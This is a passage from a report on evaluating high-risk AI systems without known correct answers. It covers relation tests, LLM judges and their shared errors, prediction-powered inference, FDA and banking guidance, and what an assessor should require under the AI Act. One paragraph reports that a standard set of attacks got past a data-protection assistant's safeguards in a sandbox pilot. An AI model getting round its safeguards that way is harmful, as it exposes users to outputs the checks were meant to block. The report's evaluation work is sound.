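The correct answer to a forecasting question is not yet known, but forecasts on related questions must still be consistent with each other. Checking this consistency is a form of metamorphic testing in which the inputs are several related questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied it to GPT-4 and found, for example, that the model predicted that sports records would get worse over time, although a record can only improve or stay the same. They also found that a system for bail decisions granted bail to a defendant only after they added a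 felony to his criminal record.

The size of an inconsistency also matters. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measure it by imagining a trader who bets against the forecaster. Suppose a credit-scoring system gives an applicant an 8% risk of default within one year and a 6% risk within two. These figures can't both be correct, because anyone who defaults within one year has also defaulted within two.

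The trader sells a contract for 8 cents that pays one euro if the applicant defaults within a year. He buys a contract for 6 cents that pays one euro if she defaults within two years. If she defaults in the first year, the payments cancel out. If she defaults in the second, he receives a euro. In every case he keeps at least the 2-cent difference in price, and this guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency.

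The researchers then compared forecasters' consistency with their accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Forecasters with fewer or smaller inconsistencies tended to have better Brier scores.

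This supports using consistency for an early comparison between forecasters, but not for estimating the accuracy of any one of them. As with relation tests, a system that gives every applicant the same forecasts can be perfectly consistent. A provider comparing versions of one system can also find that the more consistent version is less accurate. In *LGMT*, telling DeepSeek Reasoner to reason in steps made it more accurate and less consistent.

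A provider of credit-scoring software can run these checks before sale and calculate Brier scores later, as loans mature. After doing this for a few versions, the provider would know whether consistency had predicted accuracy for its own system, at least among accepted borrowers.

### A language model as judge

A provider can also use a language model to judge whether each output is correct. The provider usually gives this judge the question, the answer and marking instructions, and may add a reference text such as the relevant benefit rules. Marking 20,000 answers this way costs far less than paying a caseworker to do it. The judge's pass rate, the share of answers it accepts, equals the system's accuracy only if the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects.

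Kim and colleagues showed how shared errors distort the result. They used one model as the judge, treating its answers to the multiple-choice questions as correct and marking other models against them. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

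For example, suppose an assistant is right on 70% of questions and the judge on 85%, and that both are wrong on 12%. Both are then right on 67%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge accepts:

67% + 0.6 × 12% ≈ 74%

Mistakes shared with the judge raise the assistant's score by four percentage points. Having the judge mark more answers would not reduce this error. A judge given the benefit rules may make fewer such mistakes than one without them, but the provider would need labels to find out.

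Language models acting as judges can also favour their own text, as earlier experiments cited by Kim and colleagues found. This is not necessarily bias, since a model's own answer may be better. Kim and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could distinguish bias from a justified preference. They found that some judges considerably overstated the accuracy of other models from the same company, so a provider does not avoid the problem by having a different model from that company do the judging.

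A panel of AI judges provides less evidence than the same number of independent judges would. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which the votes of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. In Gorbett and colleagues' own experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, even after a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes".

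Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to measure the judge's errors separately for each system it marks. A judge that was reliable for last year's assistant may be too lenient with this year's, especially if the new assistant and the judge share an underlying model.

### A small labelled sample that corrects a large automatic one

Prediction-powered inference puts that recommendation into a formula. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The provider has a judge mark a large number of outputs and an expert label a small random sample, which the judge marks too. The labelled sample shows how far the judge's pass rate is from the truth, and the provider subtracts the difference:

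estimated accuracy = judge's pass rate on the large set − (wrong passes − wrong failures) ÷ n

A wrong pass is an incorrect output that the judge accepts, a wrong failure is a correct output that the judge rejects, and n is the number of labelled outputs.

Suppose a judge passes 92% of 20,000 answers from the benefits assistant. A caseworker labels 200 others, chosen at random from the same month's answers. On these, the judge wrongly passes 13 and wrongly fails 1:

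92% − (13 − 1) ÷ 200 = 92% − 6% = 86%

The margin of error depends on both samples. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. Its error is +1 for a wrong pass, −1 for a wrong failure and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its errors is 14 ÷ 200 − 0.06² = 0.0664. With 95% confidence, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.0736 ÷ 20,000 + 0.0664 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

If the provider used only the 200 labels, and 172 of those answers were correct, it would also estimate 86%, but with a margin of about 4.8 points. It would need about 360 labels to reach 3.6 points without the judge, so the judge saves the caseworker about 160 labels, a useful but modest gain.

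Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. Having the judge mark another 20,000 answers would hardly change the margin, but another 200 labels would reduce it to about 2.6 points if the judge's error rates stayed the same.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge had wrongly passed 20 answers and wrongly failed 8, the estimate would still be 86%, but the margin would grow to about 5.1 points, wider than with the labels alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with the expert. With the best weight for this judge, about 0.4, the margin would be about 4.6 points.

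The formula can also make a judge look too reliable. If the judge made no mistakes on the 200 labelled answers, the calculated margin would be only about 0.4 points, but by the 3 ÷ n rule the judge could still be wrong up to about 1.5% of the time. When there are few or no disagreements, the provider should use a method for rare events instead of this approximation.

The method is much easier to defend than a raw pass rate because it does not assume that the judge is accurate. It still assumes that the expert's labels are acceptable and that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs the provider's claim covers. Labelling only the answers on which models disagree would break the second assumption, unless the provider corrected for how it chose them.

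An overall estimate also gives little information about accuracy for small groups. Annex IV requires the provider to report the expected accuracy for specific groups, so the provider would need more labels from each group and a separate correction for each.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Labels needed | Main assumption | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with another system | None to run; some to measure shared errors | The systems rarely make the same mistake | At least one system is wrong where they differ, if only one answer is correct |
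| Estimate from confidence | A labelled set for calibration | Confidence and accuracy are linked in the same way on new data | An estimated accuracy, for data similar to the calibration set |
| Estimate from agreement | None to run; some to check the estimate | Errors are independent, or their overlap is known | A minimum average error rate when there are two possible answers; an accuracy estimate only if the assumption holds |
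| Logical checks on forecasts | None | The logical rule applies to the questions | Some forecasts must be wrong |
| Language model as judge | None to run; some to measure its errors | The judge's wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out | The share of outputs that this judge accepts |
| Prediction-powered inference | Often a few hundred, chosen at random | The expert is right and the labelled sample is representative | Accuracy with a margin of error |

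Prediction-powered inference suits the benefits assistant because a caseworker can label any answer. When examiners disagree about essays, the same calculation estimates the AI system's agreement with the examiners who supplied the labels.

No expert can label refused credit applicants, but a lender could obtain labels by granting small loans to 200 randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse. At the 66% rate that Monedo found among borrowers it had not scored, about 130 of those loans would go bad, and the rate among refused applicants would probably be higher. The bad loans would cost the lender money and leave some borrowers in debt, but the losses would be far smaller than those from Monedo's 1,967 unscored loans. The results would give the provider its first direct measurement of the system's accuracy on people the lender turns away.

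## How do regulators in medicine and banking treat evidence without a reference answer?

A laboratory that develops a new test for an infection may be able to compare it only with an older test that is sometimes wrong. A bank that adopts a new credit model has to wait months or years to learn whether the model's predictions were right. US regulators have published advice on both situations, and much of it also applies to AI systems.

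### Agreement between two imperfect tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including diagnostic tests, before they go on sale. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers tests that give a yes-or-no result. The guidance is not binding, but it describes what the agency considers sound practice for manufacturers.

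Its advice depends on whether a reference standard exists, meaning the best available method for establishing whether someone has the condition. This might be one test, several tests combined, or what happens to the patient later. With a reference standard, a manufacturer can report two measures of accuracy:

sensitivity = share of people with the condition who test positive

specificity = share of people without the condition who test negative

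If the manufacturer can only compare its product with some other method, it does the same arithmetic but reports the results as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". The FDA illustrates this with 220 people who take a new test and an older, imperfect one:

| | Older test positive | Older test negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 40 | 5 |
| New test negative | 4 | 171 |

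positive percent agreement = 40 ÷ 44 = 90.9%

negative percent agreement = 171 ÷ 176 = 97.2%

The two tests agree on 211 of the 220 people, or 95.9%. In the example, a reference standard then shows who really has the condition:

| | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Only the new test positive | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the older test positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
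| Both tests negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test gives eight wrong results. The older test gives the same wrong result in seven of those cases, so disagreements between the tests reveal only one of the eight errors. The new test's sensitivity is 44 ÷ 51, or 86.3%, which is lower than its positive percent agreement.

Agreement also depends on who takes part in the study. If the study had included four times as many people without the condition, positive percent agreement would have fallen from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test had changed. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the new test might be worse or better than the older one. The FDA says no statistical method can determine which test is better from the comparison alone. Some statistical models estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement, but different models can fit the same data equally well and give very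 different estimates. The agency therefore recommends reporting results from several models.

The same naming rule suits an essay-marking system tested against examiners' marks: its provider should declare agreement with the examiners, not accuracy.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

The manufacturer in the example may want to know which test was right in the nine cases where they disagreed. It retests those nine people with the reference standard and finds that the new test was right eight times and the older one once. Statisticians call this discrepant resolution. The manufacturer can report these nine results, but the FDA rejects what some investigators do next, which is to use them to correct the original table:

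| | Corrected result positive | Corrected result negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 45 | 0 |
| New test negative | 1 | 174 |

Agreement now appears to be 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. A manufacturer that treated the corrected results as the truth would calculate a sensitivity of 45 ÷ 46, or 97.8%, when the real figure is 86.3%. The six people with the condition whom both tests missed are still among the 174, because nobody rechecked them.

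This kind of correction can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so it cannot make the new test look worse. As the FDA points out, even a coin toss would improve the result. It would match the new test in about half of the nine cases and raise apparent agreement to about 98%.

To estimate accuracy without this bias, the manufacturer also has to recheck some of the people on whom the tests agreed. Suppose it applies the reference standard to the nine disagreements, the 40 people with two positive results, and a random third of the 171 with two negative results. On average, it would find two of the six people whom both tests missed. Each of them represents three people, so the estimate is:

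sensitivity = (39 + 5) ÷ (39 + 5 + 1 + 6) = 86.3%

This takes 106 reference tests instead of 220, but the estimate is less precise. With two missed cases among 57 people, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from roughly 67% to 96%. Rechecking all 220 people would have narrowed the range to 74% to 93%.

Providers can make the same mistake with relation tests. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 of them on its benefits assistant and records 400 violations. Its reviewers dismiss 160 as false alarms, but nobody checks the 9,600 passes, and the provider reports a corrected violation rate of 2.4%. Some of the passes may be wrong, for example because the similarity measure failed to detect a "not". If reviewers checked a random 300 passes and found three wrong, that would suggest about 96 wrong passes in total and a violation rate of about 3.4%.

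The FDA guidance also warns against discarding unclear results. It suggests calculating the figures twice, counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative. If unclear results were discarded, a benefits assistant that answers "unclear" to the hardest tenth of questions would look better than it is. Under the guidance, the comparison method should not depend on the new test's result either. An AI provider would break that rule if it showed examiners the system's mark before asking for theirs.

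### Clinician panels as the reference

If no reference standard exists, the FDA suggests trying to construct one. Experts must agree on criteria that define who has the condition, independently of the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects samples. The manufacturer can then report sensitivity and specificity, provided it describes the constructed standard to users.

The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices goes into more detail. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and how they handled missing or unclear results. If the standard rests on clinicians' judgements, the application should also include:

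- the instructions for grading cases and the information each clinician saw;
- the number of clinicians and their qualifications;
- what the clinicians did not know when they judged the cases, and how the manufacturer combined their judgements;
- how much the clinicians disagreed with each other, or with their own earlier judgements, and whether that is normal for the task.

The last item matters because a panel's mistakes limit how well a test against it can measure a device's accuracy. Suppose three clinicians are each right in 85% of yes-or-no cases and make their mistakes independently. Their majority verdict is then right about 94% of the time (0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15), so a device that was always right would agree with the panel in only about 94% of cases. A device that had learned to copy the panel's mistakes could score higher.

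The draft refers manufacturers to the 2007 guidance for performance testing, so the FDA evidently considers its older advice relevant to AI. The draft was still not final in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the following twelve months.

Generative AI is harder to fit into this scheme because many different answers can be acceptable. The FDA asked for comments on this problem in August 2026 in a discussion paper that sets no policy, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper, as quoted by the digital health publication DHInsights, suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. The second comparison still requires someone to judge whether the device's answers or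 the clinician's are better.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a firm that helps manufacturers obtain FDA clearance, lists ten abilities that the FDA paper proposes to test. One is robustness, which includes giving reliable answers when testers repeat a question, paraphrase it or reorder the input. These are relation tests, though not called that, and they supplement tests of clinical knowledge and dose calculations.

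The paper also allows for a language model as the judge of a device's answers, if the judge is independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. Independence is a sensible minimum, but the manufacturer would still have to measure the judge's errors.

Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Its clients would save money, so it has an interest in the outcome. The argument is reasonable where clinicians can recognise a wrong answer soon after the device gives it. It is much weaker for slow or hidden harms, and in either case patients bear the risk until someone notices the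 problem.

### Four kinds of evidence about a bank's model

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, widely known as SR 11-7. The guidance asked banks to combine several kinds of evidence about their models because any single test has weaknesses.

The bank first reviews the model's design. People who did not build the model, and have no stake in its approval, examine its assumptions, data and choice of variables. They need enough expertise to find problems and enough authority to get them fixed.

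This review includes sensitivity analysis, in which the bank makes small changes to the inputs and checks that the outputs stay within an expected range. An unexpectedly large change in the outputs can mean that the model is unstable. This check is close to a relation test with a tolerance. The guidance also recommends changing several inputs at once, which can expose interactions that single changes miss. For example, a credit model might respond sensibly to a higher income and to a larger loan, but not to both together.

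Banks also use benchmarking as evidence, comparing the model's outputs with those of another model or with outside data, such as credit bureau records. The bank should investigate differences, but they do not prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. A close match counts in the model's favour, but the Federal Reserve and OCC warn that it can give "a false degree of comfort". This is the same problem as with the two diagnostic tests.

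Finally, the bank compares predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 accepted borrowers an 8% risk of defaulting within a year. The bank would expect about 160 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the number should fall between about 136 and 184 in 95% of cases. If 200 default, the bank has to find out why. The model may have left out something important, or a recession may have affected many borrowers at once.

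The guidance says that testing on data held back during development does not replace this comparison. For long-term loans, the bank should also track early warning signs, which might include missed payments in the first few months, but these do not replace the final comparison either. If a bank has too little data to validate a model before using it, it should document this, tell the model's users and senior managers, and compensate with other controls. For instance, it could limit the size of the loans the model may approve.

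A provider of credit-scoring software could adopt the same timetable. It would report relation tests and benchmarks before the sale, early missed payments after a few months, and accuracy on accepted borrowers once their loans had run long enough. In each report, the provider would identify any earlier expectations that had proved wrong.

### The 2026 replacement

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It is shorter than SR 11-7, and the Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

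The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the review of the design, the comparison with outcomes and continued monitoring. It mentions benchmarking as a practical option for models whose theory is hard to assess. It no longer names sensitivity analysis, warns about false comfort or recommends reviewing every model at least once a year.

The guidance is also explicitly voluntary. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

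The guidance covers conventional AI models, such as most credit-scoring systems, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems. US banking guidance therefore gives little specific help with a system like the benefits assistant. The 2011 text is still more useful to an assessor who wants detailed questions to ask, even though no US supervisor now applies it.

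### Where the comparison with AI conformity assessment fails

The FDA's remedy for selective rechecking works only if the manufacturer can apply a reference standard to at least some people. For refused loan applicants, the standard would be whether they repay, which a lender can learn only by lending to some of them. Essays on which examiners legitimately disagree have no reference standard.

Banks also have easier access to outcomes than most AI providers. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, and under US guidance it should check the models it buys as well as those it builds. Under the AI Act, the provider has to establish accuracy before sale, but its customers hold the repayment records. A provider that wants to compare predictions with outcomes would need contracts that guarantee access to those records.

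Model testing in banking also has a different purpose from testing under the AI Act. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Bad loans show up in a bank's accounts, but when a model wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, the bank only misses out on some interest it never expected to earn. A model could therefore perform well in every comparison with outcomes and still treat many applicants wrongly. The AI Act is supposed to protect those applicants, so evidence that satisfies a bank's risk managers may not be enough.

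Medical manufacturers also submit their results to FDA reviewers, who can ask for the original table and question how the manufacturer chose its reference standard. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, a provider of credit-scoring software assesses its own system. No outside reviewer has to examine the provider's figures before the system goes on sale, even if it reports agreement as accuracy or rechecks only the cases that make its system look bad.

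## What should an assessor require before accepting relation tests as evidence?

The provider of a credit-scoring system will usually judge its own tests, because the AI Act assigns such systems to conformity assessment by internal control. A lender, a court or a public authority may later read the file documenting those tests. All of them need to know which claims relation tests can support and how to recognise tests that almost any system would pass.

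### What a passed test can prove

A long run of passes on randomly chosen applications limits how often the relation can fail, and for some claims that is all an assessor needs to know. However, *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) points out that consistently wrong outputs also pass. This is the main reason some testers see relation tests purely as a way to find faults.

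Relation tests can be sufficient evidence for claims about equal treatment. If a provider claims that an applicant's recorded sex never affects the decision, the relation being tested is the claim itself, so the assessor doesn't need to know the correct decision. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues, who proposed testing tax software by comparing similar taxpayers, come closest to holding that relation tests are sufficient for such claims.

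Relation tests are sufficient only for claims that outputs stay the same or change in a stated way. Robustness claims often go further. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that has to keep a minimum accuracy on noisy images, a requirement nobody can check without labels.

A more ambitious view is that relation tests can support a claim about accuracy if the provider adds a labelled sample. Cho and colleagues' results point in this direction, since their relation tests exposed wrong answers that their comparison with labels had not covered. Suppose the benefits assistant answers only "entitled" or "not entitled", and the provider tests 20,000 questions, each with one paraphrase. It finds 800 real violations, or 4%. Exactly one answer is wrong in each of these pairs, so nobody has to label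 them. A caseworker then labels 200 randomly chosen pairs that passed, and finds that both answers are wrong in 16 of them, or 8%:

average error rate = 0.04 × ½ + 0.96 × 0.08 ≈ 9.7%

The margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points. It would have been about 3.9 points if the caseworker had labelled 200 random pairs without knowing the violation rate. The relation tests therefore make the estimate slightly more precise, but nearly all of its precision comes from the labels. An assessor can accept relation tests as part of an accuracy estimate only if the file also contains the labels.

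### Should a standard fix the threshold?

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) criticised the draft AI Act for requiring extensive documentation without setting any testable level of quality. It called for a precise definition of where a system will be used, official minimum performance requirements based on risk, and tests on independent random samples. The adopted Act still leaves the thresholds to providers, so one credit-scoring system could make twice as many errors as another and both could pass.

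The best argument against uniform thresholds is that the right threshold depends on how people use the system. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) give the example of software that detects melanoma. It should perform better than dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check-up, but lower performance may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work, and want providers to document the reasons for their choices. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) also criticises Article 15 for its lack of metrics and acceptability thresholds, but argues for standards that take context into account.

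A provider can meet almost any limit on the violation rate in relation tests by choosing easier relations, so a standard that set a limit of 1% would also have to specify the relations, the alterations and the sampling. A general standard for all high-risk systems could not do this, but a standard for credit scoring could, because some relations, such as the one about reordered bank accounts, should hold at most lenders.

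*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the provider declares a number, but the number also has to clear a minimum:

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated decline)

The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once available, a harmonised standard. Suppose the floor is 97% of relation tests passed, and the provider claims 99% and tolerates a decline of one percentage point. The threshold is then 98%. If the provider claimed only 95%, the threshold would be the 97% floor. Without a floor, the provider could lower the threshold by claiming less. The compromise therefore depends on somebody publishing a sensible floor, and the paper's example of a benchmark, HELM, covers language models and not credit scoring.

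### Thresholds that developers chose themselves

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald show how much depends on the developer's judgement. They assessed an emotion-recognition system for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. They used a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and covered two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

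Their first version chose the right one of four emotions 54% of the time. Further testing showed that its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% of a random guess. They rebuilt the system, and its accuracy rose to 68.19%, above their minimum of 60%. They concluded that it satisfied the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions, but several of their decisions are open to question:

- They do not explain why 60% is enough.
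- Accuracy on blurred images was 54.89%, below the minimum. They accepted this because whoever runs the installation can control blur.
- Average confidence rose to 78.7%, which they count as an improvement. It is about ten percentage points higher than the accuracy, which suggests that the new system is overconfident.
- Accuracy was nearly 70% for white people and 62% for African-Americans. They called the largest gap between groups, 7.85 points, acceptable without stating a limit.
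- For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.61%. They left this unresolved because they could not find more training data and older people were not the main audience. They add that other uses would require a solution before certification.

Readers can disagree with these decisions only because the researchers disclosed the figures. They also state that their exercise is not a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

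Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, tested a credit-scoring model on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. The model's accuracy was 79.5%, against a minimum of 70%. But the paper gives a class ratio of 0.429, which matches 300 borrowers in one class and 700 in the other, so a model that predicted the larger class for everybody would score about 70%. Even a general standard could require every accuracy threshold to be clearly higher than the score a model would get by always predicting the most common class.

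### Starting from the claim

Owotogbe and colleagues propose that an auditor start with a stated claim and then choose the tests. The claim must identify the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions and the criterion for success. "The system is robust" is too vague. A provider could claim that a one-letter typing error in the employer's name changes the decision for fewer than 1% of applicants to Spanish consumer lenders. An assessor can tell from this which applications to sample and which result would disprove the claim.

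The researchers derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added a 44th after reading the practitioners' comments. They recommend that standards set common rules for evidence, access, auditors' competence, reporting and reassessment. They do not prescribe a single test, metric or threshold, and providers would have to justify their choices.

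An auditor who can only query the system can run relation tests, but cannot check whether the provider trained the system on the same alterations. The audit report should explain how such limits on access restrict its conclusions. It should also disclose who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor helped to build the system. The added requirement, on components from other companies, matters because a provider that builds a benefits assistant on another company's language model, for example, may not control when that model changes.

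The practitioners agreed with 81% of the statements they rated. This is limited support, because about four in five of them had no more than three years' experience of assessing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Nobody has yet applied the requirements in a real audit or checked whether two auditors using them would reach the same conclusion. The argument for starting from a claim does not depend on the survey, because without a claim nobody can decide whether a test is relevant.

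### Records that an outsider can check

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose a common file format for compliance evidence, adapted from one that the US government requires for cloud security. Each check has fields for its metric, its threshold, the reason for that threshold, its severity and the risk it addresses. Their software runs the checks during development and stores fingerprints of the data and the trained model, so that a reader can detect later changes.

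An assessor should want to see failures recorded as they were in the credit-scoring trial. There, a ratio comparing outcomes between age groups was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50. The software recorded the failure and opened a follow-up task, which stayed open because the developers had corrected only for sex.

The trial also shows why somebody has to check the numbers. The paper's results table gives a ratio of 0.818 for the comparison between men and women, but the text gives 0.787. The minimum was 0.80, so the model passes on the first figure and fails on the second. The paper bases that minimum on the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline on employment discrimination, so a European lender would have to explain why it should apply to credit. Cilla Ugarte declares that he founded the company that develops the software.

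Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that automated compliance checks need complete, up-to-date and verifiable information. They consider a wrong finding of compliance especially harmful because nobody then repairs the system. They also note that verifying a supplier's information without direct access to it is an unsolved research problem.

Even an accurate record can mislead if the provider chose only favourable tests. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this conflict of interest in regulatory sandboxes, where providers can test systems under an authority's supervision before sale. It describes an open-source framework meant to keep a log that reveals later tampering. The framework records who selected which tests and includes the selection in the final report, so that the authority can see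 what nobody tested. The authority can also require a minimum set of tests. According to the paper, this reduces the conflict of interest but does not resolve it.

A pilot tested part of the framework on an Italian start-up's assistant for writing data-protection assessments. A standard set of attacks got past the assistant's safeguards in a significant share of cases. The developers strengthened the safeguards, and a second run of the same attacks gave better results. That improvement is weak evidence about how the safeguards handle other attacks. The test report became an appendix to the sandbox's official exit report. The pilot did not use the tamper-evident log, which remains untested in a real sandbox.

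### How weak evidence can look strong

A provider can lower its average violation rate by adding relations that hardly any system would violate. If a system violates one demanding relation in 20% of tests and never violates nine trivial ones, its average is 2% when each relation has the same number of tests. The provider should therefore report the violation rate for each relation. The measures from Fu and colleagues and Ba and colleagues can help it choose varied relations, but planted faults give more direct evidence of what the tests can detect.

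*GenMorph* (2023) uses planted faults to evaluate relations, and counts a miss when a program's output is wrong but the relation still holds. An assessor could have somebody plant 20 faults in copies of the credit-scoring system, including the exaggerated risk for self-employed applicants described earlier. If the provider's tests caught all 20, the assessor could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of similar faults (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The provider should also run its tests on a system that gives every applicant the same score. If that system passes a relation, passing it cannot show that the real system distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones.

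Relations are also too easy to satisfy if they are derived from the system's own outputs. *GenMorph* generates relations automatically and can treat a program's existing outputs as correct. This helps detect whether an update has broken something, but it is circular in a first assessment, because the system will satisfy rules that describe what it already does. An assessor should therefore require a justification for each relation from outside the system, such as a statute or an expert's reasoning.

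If a provider chooses which relations to report after seeing the results, lucky results can look like evidence of quality. Suppose a system violates each of 60 relations in 1% of cases, and the provider runs 299 tests for each. About three relations will show no violations by luck. If the provider reports only those three, it appears to have 95% confidence that each violation rate is below 1%. To prevent this, the provider should set its relations, alterations, tolerances and thresholds before the final run, and give a dated copy to somebody outside the development team. It can still refine a relation after seeing violations, and *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) describes a way to do this using test data. But the provider then has to test the refined relation on new applications.

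Training on the tested alterations also makes results look better. Autischer and colleagues trained their system on rotated, darkened, blurred and partly covered faces, then tested it on the same kinds of change. Such training is good practice, and the tests show how well the system handles those changes, but they provide little evidence about others, such as coloured stage lighting. An assessor can therefore hold back some relations. If the violation rate is 0.2% for the alterations the provider knew about and 3% for those held back, the 3% is the better guide to unfamiliar changes. The assessor needs new relations for each assessment, because held-back relations lose their value once the provider has seen them. Under internal control, a separate team at the provider or a lender that plans to buy the system could supply them.

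Many tests can also come from only a few people. Autischer and colleagues expanded 23,630 photographs into 259,930 images, eleven versions of each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which several images come from the same patient, and suggest dividing the data by patient rather than by image. The credit-scoring provider should keep all versions of an application in either the training data or the test data, and report how many independent applicants it tested.

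### What the test file should contain

The table lists what an assessor should expect to find. Entries marked "Inferred" follow from the experiments and weaknesses described so far, but no source states them as requirements.

| Item | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system version, the promised behaviour, the conditions, any exclusions and the criterion for success | Owotogbe and colleagues |
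| Source of each relation | The exact wording, the statute, expert or requirement behind it, and known exceptions | Inferred |
| Dates | When the provider fixed the relations, alterations, tolerances and thresholds | Article 9 for metrics and thresholds; inferred for the rest |
| Thresholds | Each value, the reason for it, and the score of a constant answer | Cilla Ugarte and colleagues for the reason; inferred for the constant answer |
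| Sampling plan | The intended population, how the provider chose applicants, how many it chose, and the number of follow-ups for each | *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* for random samples from a defined use; inferred for follow-ups |
| Strength of the tests | Planted faults caught and missed, results for held-back relations, and tested alterations that also occurred in training | Inferred; *GenMorph* uses planted faults in research |
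| Results | Reports of all runs, with violation rates for each relation and group of applicants | Annex IV for the reports; inferred for the breakdown |
| Human review | Random samples of violations and passes, the reviewers' instructions, and how often they disagreed | Inferred, partly from the FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests |
| Labels | For any accuracy claim, who supplied the labels, how the provider chose the sample, and the margin of error | Inferred |
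| Known failures | The status of each problem, the action taken, and the evidence that it worked or a formal decision to accept the problem | Owotogbe and colleagues |
| Gaps | What nobody tested, who selected the tests, and what the assessor could not examine | Buscemi and colleagues for the tests; Owotogbe and colleagues for access |
| Integrity | A tamper-evident log, and fingerprints of the data and the model | Buscemi and colleagues; Cilla Ugarte and colleagues |
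| Retesting | The events that require new tests, and which tests each event requires | Owotogbe and colleagues for the events; inferred for the choice of tests |

In the human review, two people should independently judge at least some of the same cases so the provider can measure how often they disagree.

Even when the violation rate is below the threshold, the provider still has to decide what to do about individual failures. Suppose the rate is 0.4%, but nearly all the violations concern applicants who recently moved from abroad. The provider should treat these violations as a single fault affecting that group. After a repair, it should repeat the failed tests and also test new applications from the same group, because the repair may have fixed only the cases that failed.

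The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes this as one of the Act's three ways of dealing with change, along with the first assessment and monitoring after sale. Smaller changes can also outdate test results. For credit scoring, the triggers for retesting should include retraining, a new cut-off or application form, a new lender or country, an update to another company's component, and a change in the law behind a relation. Practitioners in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues warned against a full reassessment after every minor change. A provider could rerun the automated tests after each update, since they cost little, and repeat the human review and labelling only if the results shift or the change affects a claim.

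### The credit-scoring claims, one by one

Suppose the credit-scoring provider has the 400 labelled applications from accepted borrowers and 3,000 unlabelled applications chosen at random from everyone who applied to the same lender last year. The provider has fixed its relations in advance and made one follow-up per application for each relation.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
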